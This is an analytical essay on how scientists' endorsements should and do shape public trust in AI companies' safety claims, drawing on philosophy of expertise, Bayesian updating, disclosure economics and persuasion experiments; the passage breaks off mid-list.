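# How scientist endorsements shape public trust in AI safety claims

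## What counts as a scientist's endorsement, and when is trust in it warranted?

AI companies often bring in scientists to support their public statements about how safe their systems are. A scientist may provide a quote for a product announcement, join an advisory council, sign an open letter, tour a laboratory and write about it, or test the system and report the results. Most readers cannot rigorously test an AI system themselves, and companies keep much of the evidence private, so readers rely on the scientist's word instead.

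Suppose a company releases a new model and quotes a professor who calls its safeguards strong. The reader learns at least that one professor was willing to say this publicly and that the company chose to publish it. The reader doesn't know whether the professor tried to break the safeguards, watched someone else try, or read a summary. The reader also doesn't know whether the company paid the professor, how many other scientists it approached, or what it would have done with a less favorable remark. The word "strong" is imprecise too, because safeguards that stop a curious teenager may not stop a trained biologist.

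A safety claim is a statement by or about an AI company that a system, or the way the company builds it, keeps some risk acceptably low. An endorsement is a scientist's public act of support for a safety claim, from a quoted sentence to a signed evaluation report. The professor's word "strong" doesn't specify a risk or a level of risk, so it is hard to tell which safety claim the professor has endorsed.

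### Six forms of endorsement

Endorsements differ in how much checking usually lies behind them. The table runs from least to most.

| Form | What the scientist does | What usually lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch quotation | Supplies a sentence or two for an announcement | A briefing or preview, sometimes earlier advice on the product |
| Advisory council seat | Meets company staff regularly and advises them | Discussion of plans and drafts |
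| Signed statement | Puts a name to a text, often one that others drafted | The signer's own knowledge of the field |
| Report of a hosted visit | Describes a visit to the company's premises that the company arranges, guides and often pays for | Whatever the company chose to show |
| Commissioned review | Examines a system or document at the company's request | Tests or close reading, within limits that the company sets |
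| Embedded assessment | Works as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access to internal systems or staff | Repeated checks over time |

The order is approximate, because a specialist who signs a statement may have worked on the question for twenty years, and a council member may see drafts that no reviewer sees.

OpenAI's launch announcement *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, quotes two outside experts. Trusted Contact lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems, and then its human reviewers, conclude that the user may be in serious danger of self-harm. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, is "encouraged" by the feature. Arthur Evans, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association, says that social connection protects people in distress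 and that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to seek help.

Both speakers know their subject, and their remarks are sensible. But neither addresses the most likely failures of the feature, which are that the automated system misses someone in danger, that it raises a false alarm, or that reviewers don't meet OpenAI's one-hour target. Evans's point about social connection would be true even if the detector did not work.

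OpenAI identifies De Choudhury as a member of its advisory council, which it introduced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council includes researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. They advise OpenAI, pose questions and help define healthy interaction with AI through regular check-ins and recurring meetings. Their role doesn't include testing finished products, and OpenAI says it remains responsible for its own decisions. The council still lends support to products. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was working closely with council experts as it prepared the Trusted Contact feature. A council seat is therefore a kind of standing endorsement, which the company can attach to one product after another without asking the member for a new statement each time.

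Outside reviews appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model's abilities and risks. In the June 2026 card for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Anthropic concluded that the more capable model remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and added that external testing by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, was consistent with this conclusion. Anthropic used nearly the same words for the later Claude Fable 5.1. METR's support in that card covers only the risk from automated AI research and development, so it does not amount to a finding that the model is safe overall. In the surrounding sentences, Anthropic describes its judgement on biological weapons as somewhat uncertain and raises its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

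The summary is also in Anthropic's own words. "Consistent with" could describe either a demanding test that could easily have contradicted the company or a brief one that never could have. A reader needs the evaluator's own account to tell which it was.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A sentence from a famous professor may persuade more people than an evaluator's forty-page report, but whether it should is a separate question. Perceived credibility is how expert and honest an audience thinks a source is. Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable the source is on the claim in question. An opinion poll can measure perceived credibility, but not whether trust is warranted.

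The distinction between trust and trustworthiness owes a lot to the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 British poll in which 90 percent of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists. Such figures record attitudes to whole professions, which people can hold whatever the evidence. Inferring trustworthiness from them is like an advertiser claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. O'Neill sees a very deep reason why evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to get: untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, or they would fail at once.

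O'Neill's talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* adds that trusting someone always means trusting them to do something. If people are asked whether they trust greengrocers, the sensible reply is "To do what?" O'Neill might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. It is therefore better to aim for trust in people who are competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter, and refusal of trust to those who are not, than for more trust overall.

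People can miss that aim by trusting what is untrustworthy or distrusting what is trustworthy, and O'Neill gives an example of each. Investors, some of them professionals, gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles, which put their own and other people's children at risk. Both mistakes can also happen with AI. A parent who accepts a psychologist's praise for a chatbot's teen protections may leave a child with a system that misclassifies the child as an adult. A hospital that ignores a careful outside test because the developer arranged it may choose an untested tool instead. Undeserved distrust also harms people, though public debate about company-backed science tends to focus on gullibility.

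### Four conditions

A scientist's endorsement deserves more trust when the scientist is competent to judge the specific claim, has access to the evidence, is independent of the company, and is free to publish a negative verdict.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson ranks competence in eight levels. From lowest to highest, they are (1) laypeople, (2) people with a science degree or a distant applied profession, (3) scientists with doctorates in other fields, (4) outsiders with a relevant side skill such as statistics, (5) scientists with training in the field, (6) those who regularly publish in it, (7) those whose work other experts build on, and (8) the field's leaders. A person's testimony should carry more weight at each higher level, with the steepest increases over the top three. On highly technical subjects,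 Anderson counts a scientist from another field as having low expertise.

For AI products, a scientist's field is too broad a measure of what they are qualified to endorse. A specialist in adolescent depression may be the right person to judge how an alert to a parent should be worded, but not know how often the classifier that triggers it is wrong.

A speaker's access to the facts is separate from their ability. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. You then lose that reason, even if the speaker has excellent eyesight.

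Anderson treats access and skill together as parts of expertise, which works well enough where scientists share their data. In AI, a scientist may have the skill to assess a claim but lack the access needed to check it. The Norwegian research institute Simula, in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. Simula noted that such practices are common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some points. Benchmark scores mostly measure ability, not safety, but the same obstacle applies to safety measurements. A scientist who has only the published card can judge whether its reasoning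 is coherent, but has to accept many of its measurements without checking them.

A scientist is not independent if they have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or other stake that could bias their judgement of the claim. Such a stake can lead to lying, but also to subtler bias. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and whose future work depends on how they perform now. He also cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap does not prove that the company-funded studies were wrong, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but it does make a favourable result from a company-funded study weaker evidence.

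A funding disclosure tells the audience who paid the scientist or funded the research. People can then apply a trust discount, the amount by which they lower their belief in a finding when they learn of a conflict of interest, though their discount may be too large or too small. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because the usual remedy of asking a second expert then fails. That worry applies to a field whose members rely on a few companies for jobs, computing power and access to models.

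The fourth condition concerns what happens after the scientist has reached a view. A company's contract may give it a right to review, meaning that it can see, delay or change an outside report before publication. The company may also publish only the remarks it likes. The public can then see only favorable verdicts even if every scientist is honest.

OpenAI's council shows how the public record can be one-sided without anyone saying anything false. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. The council opposed the plan unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Its eight members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly find a way to use the mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's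 adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. The company's age detection did at one point mistake minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It cited other priorities, internal concerns and technical challenges, but said the mode was still coming, The Decoder reported.

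The council's objection reached the public through a newspaper, while a member's praise for Trusted Contact appeared on OpenAI's site in May, with the member's name, chair and university. This doesn't prove that OpenAI silenced anyone. But when OpenAI introduced the council, it promised to share the results of the council's work and didn't mention any reports by the members themselves.

The episode is also a reason not to dismiss company advisers automatically. A reader who writes off everyone on a company's council as bought would have had to discard the unanimous warning along with the praise. The warning also somewhat resembles testimony against interest, a statement that appears to harm the speaker if people believe it, since advisers who oppose a company's plan risk their standing with the company.

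Meeting one of the four conditions does not necessarily make up for failing another. Independence, for example, cannot make up for a lack of access to the evidence. A conflict of interest is easier to repair, because a scientist with a stake in the outcome can publish tests that rivals can repeat, so that readers no longer depend on the scientist's word.

### A laureate at a demonstration

A Nobel laureate in physics might spend an afternoon at an AI company, watch staff demonstrate a new model, and then praise its safety. The laureate's perceived credibility would be very high, but on Anderson's ladder the laureate stands on the top rung for physics and usually on the third for AI safety. One exception is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 physics prize for work on neural networks and is a leader in machine learning, though even he might defer to a virologist on whether a model's answers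 would help someone build a weapon.

The laureate's limited access to evidence is the worse problem. The company picks the prompts for a demonstration, and the laureate sees the model refuse twenty dangerous requests. But the safety claim is about the thousands of requests that hostile users will invent, and the laureate hasn't seen the failure rates or the records of earlier attacks.

The laureate may be independent of the company, with no shares in it, no consulting contract, and travel paid for out of their own pocket. Whether the laureate could speak freely is harder to judge. A Nobel laureate is hard to silence, but a confidentiality agreement signed on arrival would limit what the laureate could say, and the company would probably have left an unimpressed visitor out of its announcement.

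The laureate's praise is therefore decent evidence that the demonstration went well but weak evidence that the model is safe, and the prize doesn't make the evidence of safety any stronger. An unknown engineer who had a month of unrestricted testing and the right to publish would deserve more trust on the model's safety.

### What a non-expert can check

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interests or biases, and track records.

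A launch quotation usually contains no argument to assess. When experts do argue in public, a layperson who cannot follow the technical points can sometimes see that one side answers objections and the other does not. Anderson gives the example of someone who denies evolution, hears a palaeontologist list a series of fossils linking land animals to modern whales, and then repeats that no transitional fossils exist. People can see without scientific training that this does not answer the palaeontologist.

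Counting heads is riskier. Write *H* for the claim, and *X* and *Y* for the events that two scientists endorse it. How strongly both endorsements together favour *H* over its denial is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures how much the second scientist's endorsement adds. If that scientist goes along with the first 80 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the second endorsement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Five professors who praise a model after the same briefing may come close to this. Endorsements from two teams that each ran their own tests provide more evidence, because one team could have caught what the other missed.

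Credentials are quick to look up, and conflicts of interest often are too. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, since a claim that only experts can judge today may later become something anyone can check. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there will be able to check on the day. Some AI safety claims can be checked this way, such as a claim about how often an age check fails, but most claims about rare catastrophes cannot. Years without a disaster may reflect good safeguards or good luck, and companies replace their models long before anyone could tell which.

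Scholars disagree about how much these checks achieve. Anderson is optimistic, arguing that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can find out in a few clicks who the experts on climate change are and that they agree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), by contrast, doubts that weighing up rival experts reliably leaves a novice with a better-justified belief. The pessimists have the stronger case on AI so far, at least for claims about a particular new model. Anderson could point to decades of climate research papers and to surveys of them, but a model released last week has no such literature. Anderson herself advises suspending judgement on questions where trustworthy experts have not reached a consensus.

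Readers also cannot use a search engine to find out what access a scientist had or whether the scientist was free to publish. They learn this only if the scientist or the company tells them. O'Neill's remedy for this sort of problem is for those who want trust to make themselves vulnerable. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. An AI company can do something similar by giving an outside scientist the right to publish whatever the tests find, and by printing the terms of that agreement next to the endorsement.

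## How far should an endorsement change a listener's mind?

Suppose a company says its chatbot's age check mistakes fewer than one in a hundred minors for adults. A parent has no idea whether this is true and puts the chance at 50 percent. The parent then reads that a computer scientist has tested the age check and endorses the claim. How much more confident should the parent be?

How far an endorsement should change a listener's mind depends on how often the scientist would endorse such a claim if it were true, and how often if it were false. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a competent but fallible scientist endorses 90 percent of true claims of this kind and 20 percent of false ones. Out of 200 such claims, half of them true, the scientist would endorse 90 true ones and 20 false ones. Since 90 of the 110 endorsed claims are true, the listener's confidence in an endorsed claim should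 rise from 50 percent to about 82 percent.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. With *H* for the claim and *E* for the endorsement, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds on the claim after the endorsement, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. Here it is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, which is 82 percent again. A parent who started at 10 percent would end at 33 percent, and one who started at 90 percent would end at about 98 percent. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same endorsement and still disagree.

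An endorsement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the scientist would have been less likely to give it if the claim were false. If a scientist endorses 90 percent of true claims and also 90 percent of false ones, a listener who thought a claim was 50 percent likely to be true should still think so after hearing the endorsement, however eminent the scientist is.

Ordinary people seem to reason roughly this way. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which participants rated how convincing they found a proposition that an expert supported. The ratings broadly fitted a Bayesian model. But sound reasoning doesn't help much if its inputs are wrong, and a company controls several of those inputs.

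### Bias and selection

Suppose the company pays the scientist, and the money turns half of the scientist's rejections into endorsements. The scientist now endorses 95 out of 100 true claims instead of 90, and 60 out of 100 false claims instead of 20. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.6, and the parent's belief should rise only to 95/155, or about 61 percent.

The correct trust discount in this example is therefore about 21 percentage points, even if real readers apply a different one. The parent would be wrong to go all the way back to 50 percent, because the paid scientist still endorses true claims more often than false ones.

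The same bias does not weaken a negative verdict. The paid scientist rejects 5 true claims and 40 false ones, the same ratio as the unpaid scientist's 10 and 80, so a rejection from either should lower the parent's belief to about 11 percent. This is one reason testimony against interest can be persuasive, although the result assumes that payment changes the same share of rejections into endorsements whether the claim is true or false.

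A company can get a similar effect without biasing anyone. Suppose it consults five scientists, who each run their own tests and report honestly, and then accurately quotes one who was favorable. If the claim is true, at least one of the five will almost certainly endorse it. If the claim is false, each scientist has an 80 percent chance of rejecting it, so the chance that all five reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The company therefore has a 67 percent chance of getting a favorable verdict to quote even when the claim is false. The parent's belief should rise to about 60 percent, but a parent who doesn't know about the other four scientists will raise it to 82 percent.

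If the company consulted twenty scientists, it would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one who endorsed the claim even if it were false, so the quotation would be almost no evidence. Bias strengthens this selection effect. If all the scientists were biased as above, the company would have the same 99 percent chance after consulting only five.

### Several endorsements at once

Suppose the company publishes all five verdicts, and all five are favorable. If each scientist ran separate tests and their mistakes are unrelated, the parent can multiply the odds by 4.5 five times. The result is about 1,845 to 1, or a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

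But perhaps only one of the five ran any tests, and the other four repeated that scientist's briefing. If they would have repeated it whether or not it was true, which makes them what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors, the parent should stay at 82 percent. If the briefing came from company staff who would have praised the age check whether or not it worked, even 82 percent would be too high. Two scientists who each ran their own tests would justify a belief of about 95 percent, more than five who rely on one scientist's tests.

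Many real cases fall in between. Goldman notes that an expert can add something without running a new test, by starting from a colleague's reasons, looking for objections the colleague missed, and finding that they fail. Suppose a scientist who reads the original test report and checks the code would agree with the report 95 percent of the time if it is right and 70 percent of the time if it is wrong. The scientist's agreement would then raise the parent's confidence from 82 to about 86 percent, a useful gain but far smaller than a new test would provide.

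In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, which he calls the non-independence principle, and says that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Applying the principle too quickly is certainly a risk. A scientist who merely repeats a colleague's verdict may have chosen that colleague carefully, in which case the repetition is some evidence that the colleague is reliable. Goldman's formula can account for this, since such a scientist is more likely to repeat a correct verdict than a mistaken one. But five people whom a company invited to the same briefing seem to have had little room for careful choice, because the company chose the briefer.

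### What an unpublished review tells the public

If the parent knows that the company commissioned a review and got a negative verdict, the parent's belief should fall to 11 percent. But companies seldom announce negative verdicts, so the parent would more often know only that a review took place and that the company announced no verdict.

Two economists showed in 1981 that this kind of silence can be as informative as an announcement. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller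 says nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty.

The argument is called unravelling because one seller after another loses the reason to stay silent. A seller with 100 apples will say so, to avoid getting the price of an average box. Buyers can then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the empty box.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he holds back is unfavorable, so his best response is to disclose everything. By the same argument, a company with a favorable review of its age check will publish it, so a parent who sees no review should infer a negative verdict and revise their estimate to 11 percent. The company then gains nothing by hiding a negative review.

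Some favorable reviews may go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as the company replacing the product before the report was ready. If a tenth of favorable reviews never appear, the parent's estimate should be about 19 percent.

Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a limited number of reports. The salesman shows them the most favorable ones, and they infer that the rest are no better than the worst one they have seen. Similarly, when a press release had room for only one quotation and the company quoted one of five scientists, the parent's belief could still rise to 60 percent because the other four might also have been favorable. But if the parent knows that the company consulted five scientists and had room on its web page to publish all their opinions, the parent should infer from a single endorsement that the other four were negative, and belief should fall to about 0.1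 percent.

All of this depends on the parent knowing that the reviews exist. Milgrom notes that his model lets buyers verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open the case where they can't tell how much data the salesman has. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) takes up a similar problem to explain why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price. If managers sometimes have no news, investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has nothing to report.

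Suppose half of all companies commission a review, whether or not their claims are true, and publish only favorable verdicts. Out of 200 claims, half of them true, companies submit 100 for review and publish 45 correct endorsements and 10 mistaken ones. Of the 145 claims with no published review, 55 are true, so silence should lower the parent's belief only from 50 to 38 percent. If one company in ten commissions a review, silence should lower it only to 48 percent, so a company can hide an unfavorable review more safely when outside reviews are rare.

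Real advisers can be in a similar position. The public knew that OpenAI had a wellbeing council, but learned what the council thought of the planned erotic mode only when a newspaper reported it.

People who know that someone is withholding information may still not draw the right conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which senders could disclose information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence, at least without repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. A laboratory game is artificial, but parents are probably in a worse position to judge than the participants were, since they hardly ever find out what an unpublished review said.

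### Cheap talk and costly signals

The unravelling argument also requires statements that someone can check. Grossman gives the example of a diamond seller who states a stone's weight, which any buyer can verify with a scale. He contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim that is hard to verify, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. A professor's remark that safeguards are "strong" is hard to verify for the same reasons.

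Economists call a statement cheap talk if it affects people's payoffs only through how listeners respond. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer who must choose between a demanding job and an undemanding one for Sally, who alone knows how able she is. Suppose Sally would prefer the demanding job only if she is able. Then she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. An AI company that wants the public to think its product is safe, whether or not it is, resembles Sally in the second case.

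A speaker's and a listener's interests usually overlap only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that talk in such cases can convey information, but only coarsely, and that it can convey more as their interests become more similar.

For example, suppose an AI system has a safety score between 0 and 1 that only the company knows, and the public considers every score equally likely. The company wants the public to believe the score is 0.1 higher than it is, but no higher, because users who relied on the system too heavily would get hurt and blame the company. If the company announced exact scores, the public would subtract 0.1, the company would add more to compensate, and the numbers would become meaningless.

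Two vague words can still be credible, however. Suppose everyone understands "weak" to mean a score below 0.3 and "strong" to mean a score above it. On hearing "weak", the public estimates 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "strong" it estimates 0.65. A company with a true score of 0.25 would like the public to believe 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the company honestly says "weak", because "strong" would raise the public's estimate too far above what the company wants. The drawback is that "strong" covers everything from a mediocre 0.31 to a perfect 1. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public could learn nothing from any choice of words.

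Farrell and Rabin point out that listeners could rationally ignore cheap talk altogether. They think real people more sensibly start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

A scientist may be a better source than the company because the scientist's interests are often closer to the public's. A computer scientist who says that the age check misses fewer than 1% of minors risks embarrassment if a rival finds that it misses 12%. Calling the age check "encouraging" carries very little risk, because no later finding could prove the remark wrong.

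If words are too easy to say to be convincing, the speaker can do something difficult instead. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence considers an employer who can't observe how productive job applicants are. Less capable applicants are worth 1 to the employer and capable ones are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs less capable applicants *y* and capable ones only *y*/2, because they find studying easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less capable applicant who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and would be better off skipping it and taking 1. A capable applicant who got it would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. Only capable applicants get the education, so the employer can tell the groups apart, even if the education teaches nothing useful. In Spence's example, any threshold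 between 1 and 2 separates the groups.

The signal works because it is harder for less capable applicants to send, not just because it is expensive. A company could pay a famous scientist a million dollars for a quotation, but the price would be the same whether its age check was good or bad, so a parent couldn't learn anything about the age check from the payment.

If a competent scientist has the right to publish whatever the tests find, a company's agreement to be tested can itself be evidence. Suppose a company gains 1 from a published endorsement and loses 1 from a published rejection. A company with a true claim is endorsed 90 percent of the time, so it can expect to gain 0.8. A company with a false claim is endorsed 20 percent of the time, so it can expect to lose 0.6. If companies know whether their claims are true, only those with true claims will agree to the test, and the parent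 learns something before any results come out. But if endorsements are valuable enough, companies with false claims will agree too. If an endorsement were worth 5 and a rejection still lost the company only 1, a company with a false claim could expect to gain 0.2. Companies may also be sincerely mistaken about their own products, in which case their agreement shows little more than their confidence.

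Spence adds that signalling costs help make signals credible, as reputation does for people who appear in a market often. An evaluation organisation that publishes reports every few months has a reputation for accuracy to protect, but a physicist who comments on AI safety once may have no such reputation on that subject.

### What a member of the public can estimate

The parent's calculation needs more information than most announcements contain.

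| Input | What an outsider can usually find out |
|---|---|
| Belief before the endorsement | A rough range, from how similar products have performed |
| Chance of endorsing a true claim | A rough guess from the scientist's field and methods |
| Chance of endorsing a false claim | Little, unless the scientist describes the tests or has published negative verdicts before |
| Payment and other ties | Often whether they exist, but not how far they affected the verdict |
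| Whether several endorsers used the same evidence | Sometimes, if they describe how they reached their views |
| Number of scientists the company consulted | Almost nothing, unless the company says |
| Whether an unpublished review exists | Almost nothing, unless someone announces or leaks it |

The parent needs only a rough guess of how often the scientist endorses true claims. If the rate is 70 percent instead of 90, the parent's belief after an endorsement is 78 percent instead of 82. The chance that the scientist endorses a false claim matters much more. If that chance is 5 percent, the parent's belief should be 95 percent, but if it is 50 percent, the belief should be only 64 percent. A famous name or an impressive title is least useful for estimating this chance. The scientist's past rejections are a better guide, since they show that the scientist is at least able to reject a claim.

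The number of scientists consulted is the hardest input to guess, and simply averaging the results of different guesses gives the wrong answer. Suppose the parent thinks the company is equally likely to have asked one scientist or twenty, and that either way it would quote one favorable verdict if it got one. The parent's belief should be 82 percent if the company asked one scientist and 50 percent if it asked twenty. Without knowing which, the parent should settle on 62 percent rather than the average of about 66, because a company that asks twenty scientists is more likely to get a favorable verdict, so the quotation makes it more likely that the company asked twenty.

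## How much does a scientist's name change what people believe?

To measure how much a source affects opinion, psychologists usually give everyone the same message, tell some people that it comes from a respected source and others that it comes from a doubtful one, and compare their opinions afterwards. The respected source is moderately more persuasive at first, but its advantage is only about half as large two weeks later. The advantage is largest among people who know little about the subject and have no opinion on it yet, which probably describes most people who read about the safety of a new AI model.

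### The same article under two names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes the classic experiment, in which Yale history students read four articles on controversies of the day. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students were told it came from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. The other articles covered antihistamine drugs, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas, and each had its own trusted and distrusted source. Every article came in two versions with opposite conclusions, and either source could appear with either version.

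The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. In that survey, 94 percent rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 percent rated *Pravda* trustworthy. Only 61 students attended all the sessions, but each read four articles, which gave Hovland and Weiss 244 cases to analyze.

The researchers counted the cases in which a student moved toward the article's conclusion and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net shift was 23 percent of cases for the trusted sources and 6.6 percent for the distrusted ones. The submarine article produced the widest gap, with 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. But only 25 students read the Oppenheimer version, so 36 percent is a net nine people. For the cinema article, the net shift was slightly larger for a gossip columnist than for *Fortune* magazine.

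The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 84 and 82 percent on a quiz, but the name affected whether they accepted the conclusion. Among students who did not already agree with an article, 50 percent thought the facts justified its conclusion when it ended with a trusted name, compared with 37 percent when the name was distrusted. A respected name can apparently make the same reasoning look better, which matters for a safety report that few readers can check.

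These figures show the difference between a trusted name and a distrusted one, not the effect of adding a trusted name to an unsigned article, because Hovland and Weiss had no neutral group. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled later experiments that did have one and found that messages from a credible source persuaded people no more than messages with no stated source. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that readers give an unnamed author the benefit of the doubt.

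An AI company's announcement already carries the company's name, so adding a professor's may make little difference if readers believe the company. If they distrust it, the professor's name could in theory make up much of the difference in belief between an article credited to *Pravda* and one credited to Oppenheimer, but only if readers see the professor as independent of the company. The Yale experiment didn't test whether they would, because each article carried a single name.

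### How quickly the effect fades

When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. The net shift in opinion toward their position had fallen from 23 to about 12 percent of cases, while the shift toward the distrusted sources' position had risen from about 7 to 14 percent.

The rise is an example of the sleeper effect, a delayed increase in the influence of a message that people at first discounted. Hovland and other colleagues had seen something similar in the Second World War, when an army film had a greater effect on American soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people may stop thinking of the source when the topic comes up, without forgetting it. Of the students who had not agreed with a distrusted source beforehand, 55 percent could still name it after four weeks.

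Later researchers had trouble reproducing the rise. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran a sleeper-effect experiment seven times, with 656 participants in all, and did not find the effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In their long series of experiments, it appeared mostly when people learned about the doubtful source after reading the message.

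Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets, most of them from American university students. They measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Between the first test and the second, usually a few weeks later, agreement with messages from discredited sources rose by 0.08 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount among people who had read no message, so on average the discredited messages gained no influence. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21, so the dependable part of the 1951 result is that a trusted name loses influence over time.

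The delayed rise was stronger when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned only afterwards that its source was doubtful. Someone who studies a company's safety report and learns only in the last paragraph that the company paid the reviewer is in roughly that position.

Reminding people who made a claim can restore the source's influence after it has faded. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), includes figures for a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland in which a trusted source began with an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the advantage had shrunk to 0.02 in one group, but had grown to 0.75 in another group that was reminded of the source just before giving their opinions. Each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the numbers are rough, but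 the difference is large.

A quotation on a product page reminds returning visitors of the scientist's endorsement. A company can also renew the endorsement's effect, which would otherwise fade, by repeating the scientist's name in later announcements, even if the scientist has done no further testing.

### When arguments matter more than names

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which may explain when a name matters. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. According to the model, people who are willing and able to do this follow a central route, and their opinions depend mostly on how good the arguments are. Others follow a peripheral route and rely on cues that take little effort to use, such as the speaker's credentials.

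Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recording which argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

- **Personal stake.** Half of the students heard that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half heard that it would come in ten years.
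- **Source.** The recording supposedly drew on a report by either a class at a local high school or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, with a Princeton professor in the chair.
- **Arguments.** The recording contained either eight strong arguments, such as evidence that the exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, or eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

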